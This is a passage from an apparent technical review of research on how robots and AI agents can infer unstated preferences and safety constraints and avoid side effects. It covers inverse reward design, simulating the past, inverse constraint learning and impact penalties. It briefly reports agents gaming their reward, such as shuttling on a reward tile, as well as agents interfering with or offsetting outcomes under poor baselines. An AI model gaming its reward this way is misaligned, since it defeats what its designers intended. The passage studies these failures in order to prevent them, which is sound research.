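In the lava example, the short route has a 99 per cent chance of being worth −6 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −106. Its average over the worst 5 per cent of cases is −26, so a robot that considers only those cases takes the 10-step detour. A robot that considers the worst half gets an average of −8 and walks through the lava. In tests by Brown and colleagues, their method achieved better expected reward and robustness than earlier methods that ignored risk or planned for it differently. However, someone still has to decide how cautious the robot should be about an object before knowing what the object is.

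Brown and colleagues' method can also measure performance relative to the demonstrator. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that the agent then imitates the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and tries to do better where the evidence is clear. A pure distance penalty does not allow for this.

Another approach is to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice, who is tuning a flight-booking agent. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks a 7-dollar nonstop flight, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent never wrongly chose one. Inverse reward design can infer from this that the nonstop flight was best, but nothing about overnight flights. In the paper's method, Alice is therefore shown a small set of rewards and picks the one that gives the best result.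 If the pair is well chosen, she compares a 6-dollar overnight flight with an 8-dollar daytime one, neither of which was the best available, and her answer reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight.

The gain comes from learning how people rank options they would not choose. In simulations where the users were also simulated, asking small, random questions led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and deliberately chosen questions did better still.

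Questions about a training map without lava still can't reveal anything about lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) moves the questions to the environments the agent meets after deployment. The agent plans cautiously, collects a batch of new environments, asks about them, and carries what it has learned into the next batch. In small grid worlds, it learned how to treat unfamiliar features, so it did not have to avoid them permanently. The drawback is that a person must keep answering questions, as with the imitator that asks for help.

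### What a lived-in room reveals

People also leave evidence of what they want when nobody is recording them. If a robot enters a room where someone has lived for months and finds a vase standing in the middle of the floor, it can infer that the resident has been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm based on this observation, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past.

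The inference works by comparing possible histories. Suppose walking through the vase saves the resident 2 points of effort. Under the usual assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often, a resident who doesn't care about the vase goes round it with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. A resident who would lose 10 points by breaking it goes round with probability above 0.999. An intact vase after one trip therefore multiplies the odds that the resident cares by about 8. After two trips the factor is about 70, because a vase that breaks on either trip stays broken.

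In general, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories τ that end in the observed state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where θ are the weights of the resident's reward. It then searches for the weights that make the observed state most probable, with a prior that favours weights near zero. Each step of the search computes how ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would adjust the weights for each history, and averages these adjustments according to how probable each history is. The robot finally maximises the inferred reward plus a multiple of the reward that its user wrote.

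Shah and colleagues compared this with three alternatives in five small grid worlds. One robot followed only the written reward. Another received a penalty for any change in the room's features. A third received a penalty based on relative reachability, which measures how many states the robot makes harder to reach. The table shows which robots behaved as the user wanted.

| World | Written reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
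|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apple picking | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, easy | Yes | Only with a weak penalty | Only with a weak penalty | Yes |
| Batteries, hard | No | No | No | Yes |
| Far-away vase | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first world, the user asks the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The robot leaves the vase intact under either penalty and under the inferred reward. The algorithm also infers a reward for standing on carpet, because the resident's likely routes happen to cross carpets, but its weight is too small to cause a problem here.

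The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. Relative reachability avoided this, because a broken train can never run again. The inferred reward gave no value to the train's position and a negative value to breaking it.

In the apple world, the written reward is zero, and the only clue to what the resident wanted is a basket that was empty when the resident started and now holds two apples. From this, the algorithm inferred that the resident wanted apples in the basket, and the robot went on picking them. Robots given penalties for side effects had no reason to pick any. Shah and colleagues are not sure that robots should take up such implied tasks, because a robot might do them instead of the task its user set.

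The battery world involves a side effect that people want. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and one of the two original batteries is already gone. In the hard version, the written reward covers only the door. Under both penalties, using up a battery counts as damage, so those robots let the train stop. The algorithm that simulates the past infers that the resident put the missing battery into the train, and its robot does the same with the remaining one. It also infers that the resident disliked having batteries, because wanting a running train and wanting fewer batteries explain the evidence almost equally well.

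### Why the far-away vase breaks

In the last world, the vase is far from any sensible route between the resident's starting point and goal, but directly on the robot's route. It would have survived whether or not the resident cared about vases, so finding it intact is no evidence either way, as with lava. The algorithm returns a single best set of weights, which puts almost no weight on broken vases, so the robot walks through this one.

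Shah and colleagues found that the problem is partly fixed if the robot doesn't know where the resident started and treats every position as equally likely. Some of the possible histories then begin at the purple door, and the shortest route from there runs through the vase. The unbroken vase is therefore evidence that the resident wanted it intact, and the robot goes round it. The reward for carpet also fell to about zero, because the algorithm was no longer fitting a handful of similar routes, but the change weakened the penalty for breaking the vase in the first world. The fix depends on at least one plausible history in which the vase was in the way, so it would not protect an ornament on a high shelf that the resident never had reason to touch.

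Inverse reward design suggests a more general fix, which is to keep the whole range of plausible rewards and plan for the bad ones. The robot would then avoid the far-away vase as it avoids lava. Shah and colleagues wrote a version that samples from the full range, but they averaged the samples into one reward and dropped the method because it was slow and noisy. They mention risk-averse planning as future work, but it would bring back the pot-of-gold problem, because the robot would also avoid other things in the room that the resident's behaviour reveals nothing about.

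### When the room is a poor guide

The algorithm has to assume how long the resident has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, since one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too long a time, it learns what to avoid even more confidently, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence. But it gets worse at inferring what to do, because someone who collected only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples very much.

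People value some things that their efforts did not produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. Other conditions persist although people dislike them. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy only because he is too busy to clean it. In a shared home, the room also reflects compromises between several people, but the algorithm assumes there is only one.

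The inferred reward will also often conflict with the written one. It tends to favour leaving the room as it is, while a person who gives a robot a task usually wants something changed. Shah and colleagues added the two rewards together, which requires a well-chosen balance between them. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a person who asks for avocado toast but has nearly always chosen cake. No reward fits both the request and the past choices, so at least one source must be misleading, and multiplying the two likelihoods, as Bayes' rule would normally require, can produce nonsense.

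Their method falls back on a wider range of rewards. It simulates mixtures of runs, some by an agent rewarded for making toast and some by one rewarded for making cake, and infers a reward from each mixture. They proved that optimising any reward in the resulting range earns at least as much true reward as optimising the worse of the two original rewards. In a toy kitchen where dough can become toast or cake, a robot that keeps its options open should make the dough and then wait for more information. With this method, the robot usually did so, but it occasionally did nothing.

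This cautious method can also fail, because it accepts whatever both sources agree on, even when both are wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a variant that allows for separate errors in each feature, but it gives the robot less guidance about what to do.

### Scaling beyond grid worlds

Adding up every possible history is feasible only in a very small world. Lindner and colleagues replaced the full sum with histories that neural networks generate backwards from the observed state. One network guesses the last action, another guesses the state before it, and the two repeat the process for up to ten steps. The algorithm then runs the current policy forwards from the states where those histories begin, and adjusts the weights by

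change in θ ∝ (average feature totals going backwards) − (average feature totals going forwards)

Suppose the vase is intact, but the current reward favours breaking it. The vase is intact in the histories but gets broken in the forward runs, so the adjustment makes breaking it less rewarding. Another network learns the features by compressing each state into 30 numbers and reconstructing the state from them.

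They tested the method on simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using 1, 10 or 50 states sampled from a skilled policy. The table gives average scores over three training runs. "Similar states" is a simpler method that rewards the agent for resembling the average observed state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy to produce behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the demonstrations. GAIL received actions as well as states.

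| Task | Trained on true reward | Simulating the past (1 / 10 / 50 states) | Similar states (1 / 10 / 50) | GAIL (1 / 10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Cheetah, run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
| Cheetah, run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | −335 / −283 / 2,113 |
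| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

Simulating the past deserves only part of the credit for the impressive result that a simulated cheetah can learn to run from a single state. At running backwards, the simpler method achieved 93 per cent of the score of the policy trained on the true reward, compared with 43 per cent for the full algorithm. Each state includes the speed of every joint, which largely reveals what the cheetah is doing, whereas a photograph of a quiet room has no such clue. The pendulum scores also varied enormously, and the score of 303 is consistent with one good run out of three. The full algorithm was more clearly useful for less obvious skills, such as balancing on the front leg, which it learned fairly well from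 a single state.

None of the MuJoCo tasks involved side effects. Lindner and colleagues also reran the five grid worlds and obtained the same behaviour as the original algorithm, but they wrote the features by hand, because nothing would lead a learned feature to single out a door that is just a location on a grid. They expected the robot to learn nothing about the far-away vase, since its survival is hardly evidence of anything. That is a reasonable inference, but a robot that acts on it still breaks the vase.

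Histories longer than ten steps made the results worse, probably because errors in the backward guesses accumulated. Ten steps is very short compared with the months over which people shape a room by living in it. When Lindner and colleagues optimised the rewards learned for jumping and balancing more strongly, behaviour also got worse, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips.

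Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, searched through histories with far less computation by using techniques from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from a camera to its source. Their method needs about 10 sampled paths per possible goal, while an earlier one used more than 300,000. It works without information about how long the person has been acting, and it allows for someone who is only halfway through a task. Its answers correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people, for example about which letter blocks somebody had touched before a fire alarm interrupted them. So far, Chandra and colleagues have used it to infer people's goals and past actions, but haven't tested whether it reveals which side effects those people would mind.

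*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) returns to demonstrations, using them to guide a household agent. The agent receives a vague instruction, such as "Prepare an apple", and a few unlabelled videos or records of earlier behaviour. It infers which of the habits in them matters for the present task, picks the single most probable preference, and acts on it. A wrong guess about how to prepare an apple would do little harm. But if the agent had to infer whether an object in its way is fragile, picking the likeliest answer would discard the uncertainty that kept the Lavaland robot off the lava.

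## The case for inferring rules from what demonstrators never do

People expect a friend making toast in their kitchen not to break the plates, but they rarely think to say so. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use this example to argue that some everyday care consists of limits that hold for every task. A learned reward can only penalise breaking these limits. If breaking a plate loses 10 points and finishing early gains 11, an agent that maximises the total will break the plate to finish early. A constraint forbids breaking the plate, whatever the reward for the task.

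A constraint becomes visible when the demonstrator gives up reward to respect it. If someone takes two extra steps to walk round a vase, there must be a reason. Inverse constraint learning takes the task reward as known and works out how an agent would behave if it pursued only that reward. It then finds the high-reward runs that the demonstrator passed up and adds the constraint that best explains why. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, defend the assumption of a known reward by pointing out that it is often easy to write down what a task requires but hard to write down what it forbids. In their illustration, a lion sits on the shorter of two bridges. The simulator doesn't include the lion, so the demonstrator's choice of the longer bridge is the only clue that the shorter one should be avoided.

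### A detour on a nine-cell grid

An early version, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), samples runs that would have earned more than the demonstrator's and searches for a set of unsafe states that fits the evidence. Every better-paid run must pass through the set, and no demonstration may. Many sets can meet that condition. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ranked the candidates by likelihood. As in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a run's probability grows exponentially with its reward, but a run that breaks the constraint set C now has probability zero:

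P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over all runs that obey C. The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so C affects their probability only through Z(C), unless C forbids one of them. The best constraint therefore rules out as much as possible of the behaviour the reward alone would predict, while allowing everything the demonstrator did.

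Suppose a robot starts in the middle-left cell of a three-by-three grid, its goal is the middle-right cell, and a vase stands in the centre. The robot loses 1 point for each step up, down or sideways. We count only the seven runs that reach the goal in at most four steps without entering a cell twice. The straight run through the vase takes two steps and has probability 0.55. The other six take four steps and have probability 0.07 each. The demonstrator takes the one along the top row.

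| Forbidden cell | Predicted behaviour it removes | Probability of the demonstrated run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.07 |
| Centre | 85% | 0.50 |
| Bottom middle | 22% | 0.10 |
| Bottom left or bottom right | 15% | 0.09 |

The centre is the best single choice to forbid. Ten demonstrations along the top row would favour forbidding it over forbidding nothing by a factor of about 180 million.

Forbidding every cell the demonstrator didn't enter would fit the demonstration even better, because the demonstrated run would then have probability 1. Scobee and Sastry warn that an unrestricted search always ends this way. Their algorithm adds one forbidden state, action or feature at a time and stops when the next addition barely improves the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the same idea as a penalty on the size of the constraint set.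 Adding constraints one by one can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry proved that the chosen constraints always remove at least 63 per cent as much predicted behaviour as the best set of the same size.

The researchers also tested the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The reward came from earlier walks through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three free squares as forbidden.

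### Replacing the list of cells with a network

Nobody can list every state of a walking robot, so Anwar and colleagues trained a neural network ζ that gives each state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A run's score is the product of the scores of its steps. Training alternates between two jobs. A reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy that earns a high reward while staying within what the network currently allows. The network's parameters θ then change according to

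change in θ ∝ (average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's runs)

This raises the scores of what demonstrators do and lowers the scores of what only the policy does. If the policy walks through the vase and the demonstrators never do, that step's score falls until the policy finds another route. An extra term pulls all scores towards 1, which discourages unnecessary prohibitions.

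One of their tests involved reward hacking much like the boat race. An agent earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a golden tile, and its designers wanted it to circle a track. Trained on the reward alone, it moved back and forth on a single tile and earned more than the demonstrator. With the learned constraint, it performed about as well as the demonstrator. The method also matched the demonstrators with a simulated cheetah, whose state has 18 dimensions, and a four-legged "ant", whose state has 113. Running backwards is easier for both robots, but the hidden rule forbade them to go beyond a line behind them.

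Anwar and colleagues then transferred the ant's constraint to a different robot that had to move in a circle, and to an ant with two disabled legs. Both robots did as well as demonstrators who knew the rule. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the rule, even though those robots' runs ended as soon as they broke it. One of the simpler methods had matched Anwar and colleagues' method on the original ant, so good behaviour on the training task doesn't show that a learner has found the right rule.

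### Telling rules from habits

The nine-cell grid also shows how a habit can be mistaken for a rule. Once the centre is off limits, the routes along the top and bottom rows are equally good. If all ten demonstrations follow the top row, forbidding any bottom cell doubles the probability of each demonstration, and the algorithm adds the ban under the stopping rule that Scobee and Sastry used. The inference is reasonable if people choose independently, because all ten would then take the top row only about once in 1,024 times. But people who have all learned to keep to the same side of a corridor would take the top row every time, even if the bottom row were allowed.

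Kim and colleagues' answer is to use demonstrations of several tasks. Someone who has to fetch a cup from the bottom row will walk on it, which shows that it is allowed. Their algorithm trains one policy for each of K tasks under a shared constraint, and then picks the constraint c that best separates the trained policies from the demonstrators:

c = argmax Σ (J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c))

where πₖ is the trained policy for task k, πₖᴱ is the demonstrator's policy, J(π, c) is how much a policy violates c in an average run, and the sum runs over the tasks. The algorithm repeats both steps and keeps the constraint that works best on held-back data.

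One test used the simulated ant in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. A network trained on one destination inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

Kim and colleagues proved that, with enough tasks, a policy that obeys the learned constraint will be nearly as safe as the demonstrators on new tasks of the same kind and earn nearly as much reward. The guarantee holds on average across tasks, so the robot could still break plates in a rare one. Identifying the rule exactly takes far more data. It requires as many independent demonstrator policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 36 for the nine-cell grid with four moves. Each demonstrator must also have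 earned less reward than it could have without the rule.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* separates habits from rules by comparing people. Some drivers want the shortest route and others a scenic one, but all have to obey the speed limit. The method groups similar drivers, then learns a reward for each group and one set of constraints for everybody. It would still treat a habit that every driver shares as a rule.

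Inferring a false constraint mostly slows the robot or stops it from finishing its task. Missing a real constraint is more dangerous, and a single careless demonstration can cause that. Scobee and Sastry's method gives zero probability to any constraint that a demonstration breaks, so if the demonstrator hits a vase in one of 100 demonstrations, the method discards the constraint against hitting that vase.

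### When the rewards are unknown

The methods described so far need to know what each demonstrator was trying to achieve, which is hard to tell from traffic recordings. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that inferring the goal and the rules together as a single reward can be unsafe, however well the inference works. Suppose a household lets a robot cross a delicate rug on at most half of its trips, and crossing saves time. The best permitted policy crosses on exactly half of them. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must value both routes equally, so it also makes crossing on every trip optimal, which breaks the household's limit.

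Their alternative describes each demonstrator by a list f(π) of average feature totals, such as seconds spent too close to another car. They assume that every hidden rule sets a limit on some weighted sum of these totals. If two drivers are both within the limit, any average of their totals must be as well. The method therefore allows a policy π if its totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators':

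f(π) = Σ λᵢ f(πᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1

Suppose one safe driver spends 10 seconds of a trip close to the car ahead and none over the lane line, while another spends no time close and 4 seconds over the line. A policy that spends 5 seconds close and 2 seconds over the line must be safe. A policy that spends 10 seconds close and 4 seconds over the line might not be, because the hidden rule could limit the two behaviors in combination.

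Every policy the method allows is safe if the demonstrators were safe, even if they drove inefficiently. Lindner and colleagues proved that no larger set of policies could be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. If the demonstrators are also close to optimal, the reward lost to caution falls to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

Such a learner's policy has to match an average of the demonstrators' totals, but it can do so with movements that none of them made. Kim and colleagues are therefore only partly right to object that the learner can only replay old behaviour and may do very badly on a new task. In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from left and right turns at a junction and then had the agent drive straight on. It did so safely and earned a good reward, though it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the set of permitted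 policies was small, the search occasionally failed to find one, and the car stood still before the junction by default. Agents trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

### Hazards that nobody came near

Inverse constraint learning finds a rule only if the rule changed what the demonstrators did. Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid banned diagonal moves up and to the left, but the goal lay to the right, so hardly any run would have used those moves anyway, and the algorithm never found the ban. Inference from the state of a room failed on the far-away vase for the same reason.

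Kim and colleagues reply that a robot doesn't need to know the rule for places it has no reason to visit. The argument is reasonable while the robot's tasks resemble the demonstrated ones, but it fails when someone sends the robot somewhere no demonstrator had a reason to go.

Lindner and colleagues' method protects the far-away vase, provided that "vases broken" is one of its features. If no demonstrator broke a vase, every weighted average of their totals contains zero broken vases, so the robot must not break any. As with worst-case planning, the method can make the robot too cautious. If picking up gold is also a feature and no demonstrator picked any up, the robot must leave the gold alone. Someone also has to choose the features, and the method doesn't protect against hazards missing from the list.

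### One robot's rule may not suit another

A learned constraint may also be broader than the rule the demonstrator had in mind. A careful driver avoids hitting a tree, but also never gets so close to one at high speed that a crash is unavoidable. Control engineers call the states in which the crash has already happened the failure set. The backward reachable tube also includes every state from which failure is inevitable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube.

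A driver who never hits the tree never enters the tube either, so forbidding one or the other leads to exactly the same best behaviour, and safe demonstrations can't tell them apart. The learner ends up with the larger set because it compares how often each state s occurs:

c(s) = log(ρ(s) / ρᴱ(s))

Here ρ(s) is how often an agent with no constraint visits the state, and ρᴱ(s) is how often the demonstrator does. Under the theorem's assumptions, the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally and never visits one inside it, so the score is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else. In simulations of a car steering around a circular obstacle, Qadri and colleagues learned constraints from an agile car and a sluggish one. Each learned constraint roughly matched the tube they had computed for that car, and the sluggish car's was larger.

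The size of the tube depends on how quickly the robot can turn or stop. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop before a wall, so the learned rule forbids that speed within 10 metres of the wall. A nimbler robot that can stop in 2 metres would keep 8 metres further away than it needs to. The rule wouldn't make a truck that needs 20 metres too cautious, but the truck would have to plan ahead for its own stopping distance, because at 15 metres it can no longer avoid the wall even though it hasn't broken the rule.

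Qadri and colleagues argue that a constraint learned from a moderately agile robot would also make a clumsier one too cautious. The truck is a counterexample. If it brakes in time to miss the wall, it never enters the zone forbidden to the car, so the car's constraint doesn't make it any more cautious. The same is true whenever the more agile robot can do everything the clumsier one can.

Their analysis may help explain why transfer worked in earlier experiments, which mostly used agile simulated robots. For these robots, the tube and the failure set are nearly the same. To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several different robots and keeping only what every constraint forbids. They have not yet tested this.

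### Learning a rule without breaking it

Most neural methods need examples of violations. Anwar and colleagues' policy breaks the unknown rule repeatedly during training, which is harmless only in a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) instead use predicted violations in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They train a model of the robot's movements on safe demonstrations, randomly change the demonstrator's actions, and use the model to predict the results. If a changed run would have earned more total reward and the demonstrator was making the best permitted choices, the run must break a rule. The learner can then use it as an example of forbidden behaviour without a robot having to carry it out.

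They tested the method in four simulated mazes with hidden forbidden regions. The table gives the percentage of time each agent spent in those regions. ICSDICE is an earlier method that learns constraints from fixed recordings, and IQ-Learn imitates without learning an explicit rule. Both also received recordings that could contain violations.

| Maze | Planner given the true rule | IQ-Learn | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues |
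|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 4.2 |
| Wide | 3.2 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| Disk | 0.0 | 4.1 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| Zigzag | 6.0 | 8.6 | 20.9 | 9.3 |

The new method cut violations by at least 40 per cent compared with ICSDICE in every maze. Imitation was even safer in three of the four mazes, but it reached the goal from only 5 to 14 of the 20 starting points. On five simulated walking robots, the new method reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent compared with ICSDICE. One of the ant robots still broke the rule in about 15 of every 1,000 steps, which is far too often if each violation causes damage such as a broken vase. The method also requires the reward to be known, and the runs it predicts are only as good as its model of how the robot moves.

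Most of this research uses simulated demonstrators. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) had people steer simulated robots by keyboard because its authors knew of no public set of human demonstrations for those tasks. *DRIVE* (2025) infers driving rules from real-world data and reports that its planned routes satisfy constraints better.

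Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, learn constraints from video and have tested them on a physical robot. In one example, a person turns a hammer and inserts it into place. Software tracks a few points on each object, and the learner looks for minimum distances and required angles between them. It assumes that the person makes short, economical movements J(ξ) within limits g(ξ) ≤ 0. Leaving aside the equations for how the objects move, the best such movement satisfies

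∇J(ξ) + λ∇g(ξ) = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λg(ξ) = 0

If the hand bends away from the shortest path, ∇J is not zero, so some limit must be offsetting it, and λ measures how strongly. If λ is zero, the limit did not affect the movement. The method outperformed the baselines in both safety and success.

The learned minimum distance is the closest the demonstrator came to the object, so a person who stays unnecessarily far from a bottle teaches the robot to do the same. The method also discards limits that never affected a demonstration, because they would restrict the robot's plans for no apparent reason. A bottle that the person never had to avoid therefore gets no minimum distance.

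## The case for a separate penalty on side effects

Some researchers want the robot, by default, to leave alone anything its task does not require it to change. This default is meant for hazards that the demonstrations never covered, such as a bottle that nobody had to avoid.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argue in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that what an agent learns about side effects from human oversight depends on how varied the situations were and how well the agent generalises from them, both of which are hard to measure. They expect a penalty built into the reward to be more reliable. The penalty measures change in general, so it doesn't need a list of fragile objects.

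### Measuring change

An impact penalty compares the present state of the world with a baseline, using some measure of how far apart the two are. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the deviation and β sets its weight.

A simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But this measure reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so after breaking one vase the agent can break a hundred more at no extra cost. Relative reachability counts how much the agent has put out of reach:

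d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from state s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. The result is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

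R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary reward i if it took action a now, with later rewards discounted, and ∅ means doing nothing. The weight λ plays the same role as β. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, probably including the one the designer forgot to write down, so the agent can protect that goal without knowing what it is.

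A later proposal turns the penalty into a bonus. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. The agent earns

β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from s, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. An impossible task contributes nothing. A version with a baseline replaces Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), so the agent gains nothing by saving a task that would have become impossible anyway.

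### One vase, three measures

In the nine-cell grid with a door as the goal, walking through the vase in the centre takes the robot two steps instead of four, which saves it 2 points.

There are 17 possible states, because the robot can be in any of eight cells while the vase is intact and any of nine once it is broken. If distance doesn't matter, a robot that goes round the vase can still reach all 17, while one that has broken it can reach only 9. Relative reachability is therefore 0 for the detour and 8/17, or 0.47, for the shortcut. If every state is equally likely to be the next goal and γ is very close to 1, the future-tasks bonus is β for the detour and 9/17 of β for the shortcut.

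For the attainable utility penalty, suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 point for each step that begins with the vase intact, and another gives 1 point for each step that begins with the robot at the door. With a discount of 0.9, a point per step forever is worth 10. If the robot does nothing on its first step, it can get 10 from the vase reward and 7.29 from the door reward. If it steps into the vase, it can get 1 from the vase reward and 8.1 from the door reward. The sizes of the two changes add up to 9.81, and dividing by 17.29, the total available after doing nothing, gives a penalty of 0.57. The last step to the door adds 0.11.

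| Measure | Total for the detour | Total for the shortcut | Weight above which the detour wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability (penalty) | 0 | 0.47 | 4.25 |
| Attainable utility (penalty) | 0.18 | 0.68 | 4.03 |
| Future tasks (bonus) | 1 | 0.53 | 4.25 |

These penalties use a baseline under which the robot is penalised once for breaking the vase. The first and last rows agree because, in a world without chance events, the future-tasks bonus with a baseline gives the same incentives as relative reachability. Attainable utility also penalises the harmless detour, because every step changes how soon the robot could get to the door.

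### When the baseline is wrong

The choice of baseline hardly matters in the nine-cell room, where only the robot moves, but it matters a great deal when other things in the environment also change. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the meal counts as damage because the sushi can't be recovered once it is eaten. An agent pursuing an unrelated goal therefore takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. The researchers call this interference.

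The inaction baseline avoids the problem by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. The agent does best by lifting the vase off, collecting the points and putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

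A stepwise baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase, and from then on the safe vase is part of the baseline. Comparing the two states straight after the action misses delayed damage. A vase placed on the belt is still intact one step later, and when it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to simulate what follows from each state if the agent does nothing, and compare the results.

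Even that can fail. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulated futures include the broken vase when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized at that step. One step later, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. With an inaction baseline that runs from the start, the vase stays intact, so the agent can avoid a penalty by closing the door.

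They therefore recommend the inaction baseline, although it brings back offsetting on the conveyor belt. To prevent this, they propose changing the task reward so that the agent earns points for every step the vase is off the belt, instead of a lump sum for lifting it. The agent then loses reward if it puts the vase back. It is reasonable to handle this in the task reward, since keeping the vase off the belt is part of the task. But this means a penalty can't be designed without looking at how the task reward works.

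Chance events cause another difficulty. Suppose a person who walks into the room knocks over a vase one time in ten. The robot should not interfere on those occasions, and it should not break the vase on the other nine. To do both, it would have to know whether the person would have knocked over the vase this time. That is possible in a simulator that can replay the same random events, but hard elsewhere.

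"Doing nothing" can also be a poor reference. On a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing. A stepwise penalty therefore doesn't count coffee spilled in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a baseline is hard to define for every task. A policy cloned from ordinary driving is one candidate, but any damage that its demonstrators did out of habit would then count as normal.

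### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused a particular side effect. The attainable-utility agents used 30 random auxiliary rewards. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome.

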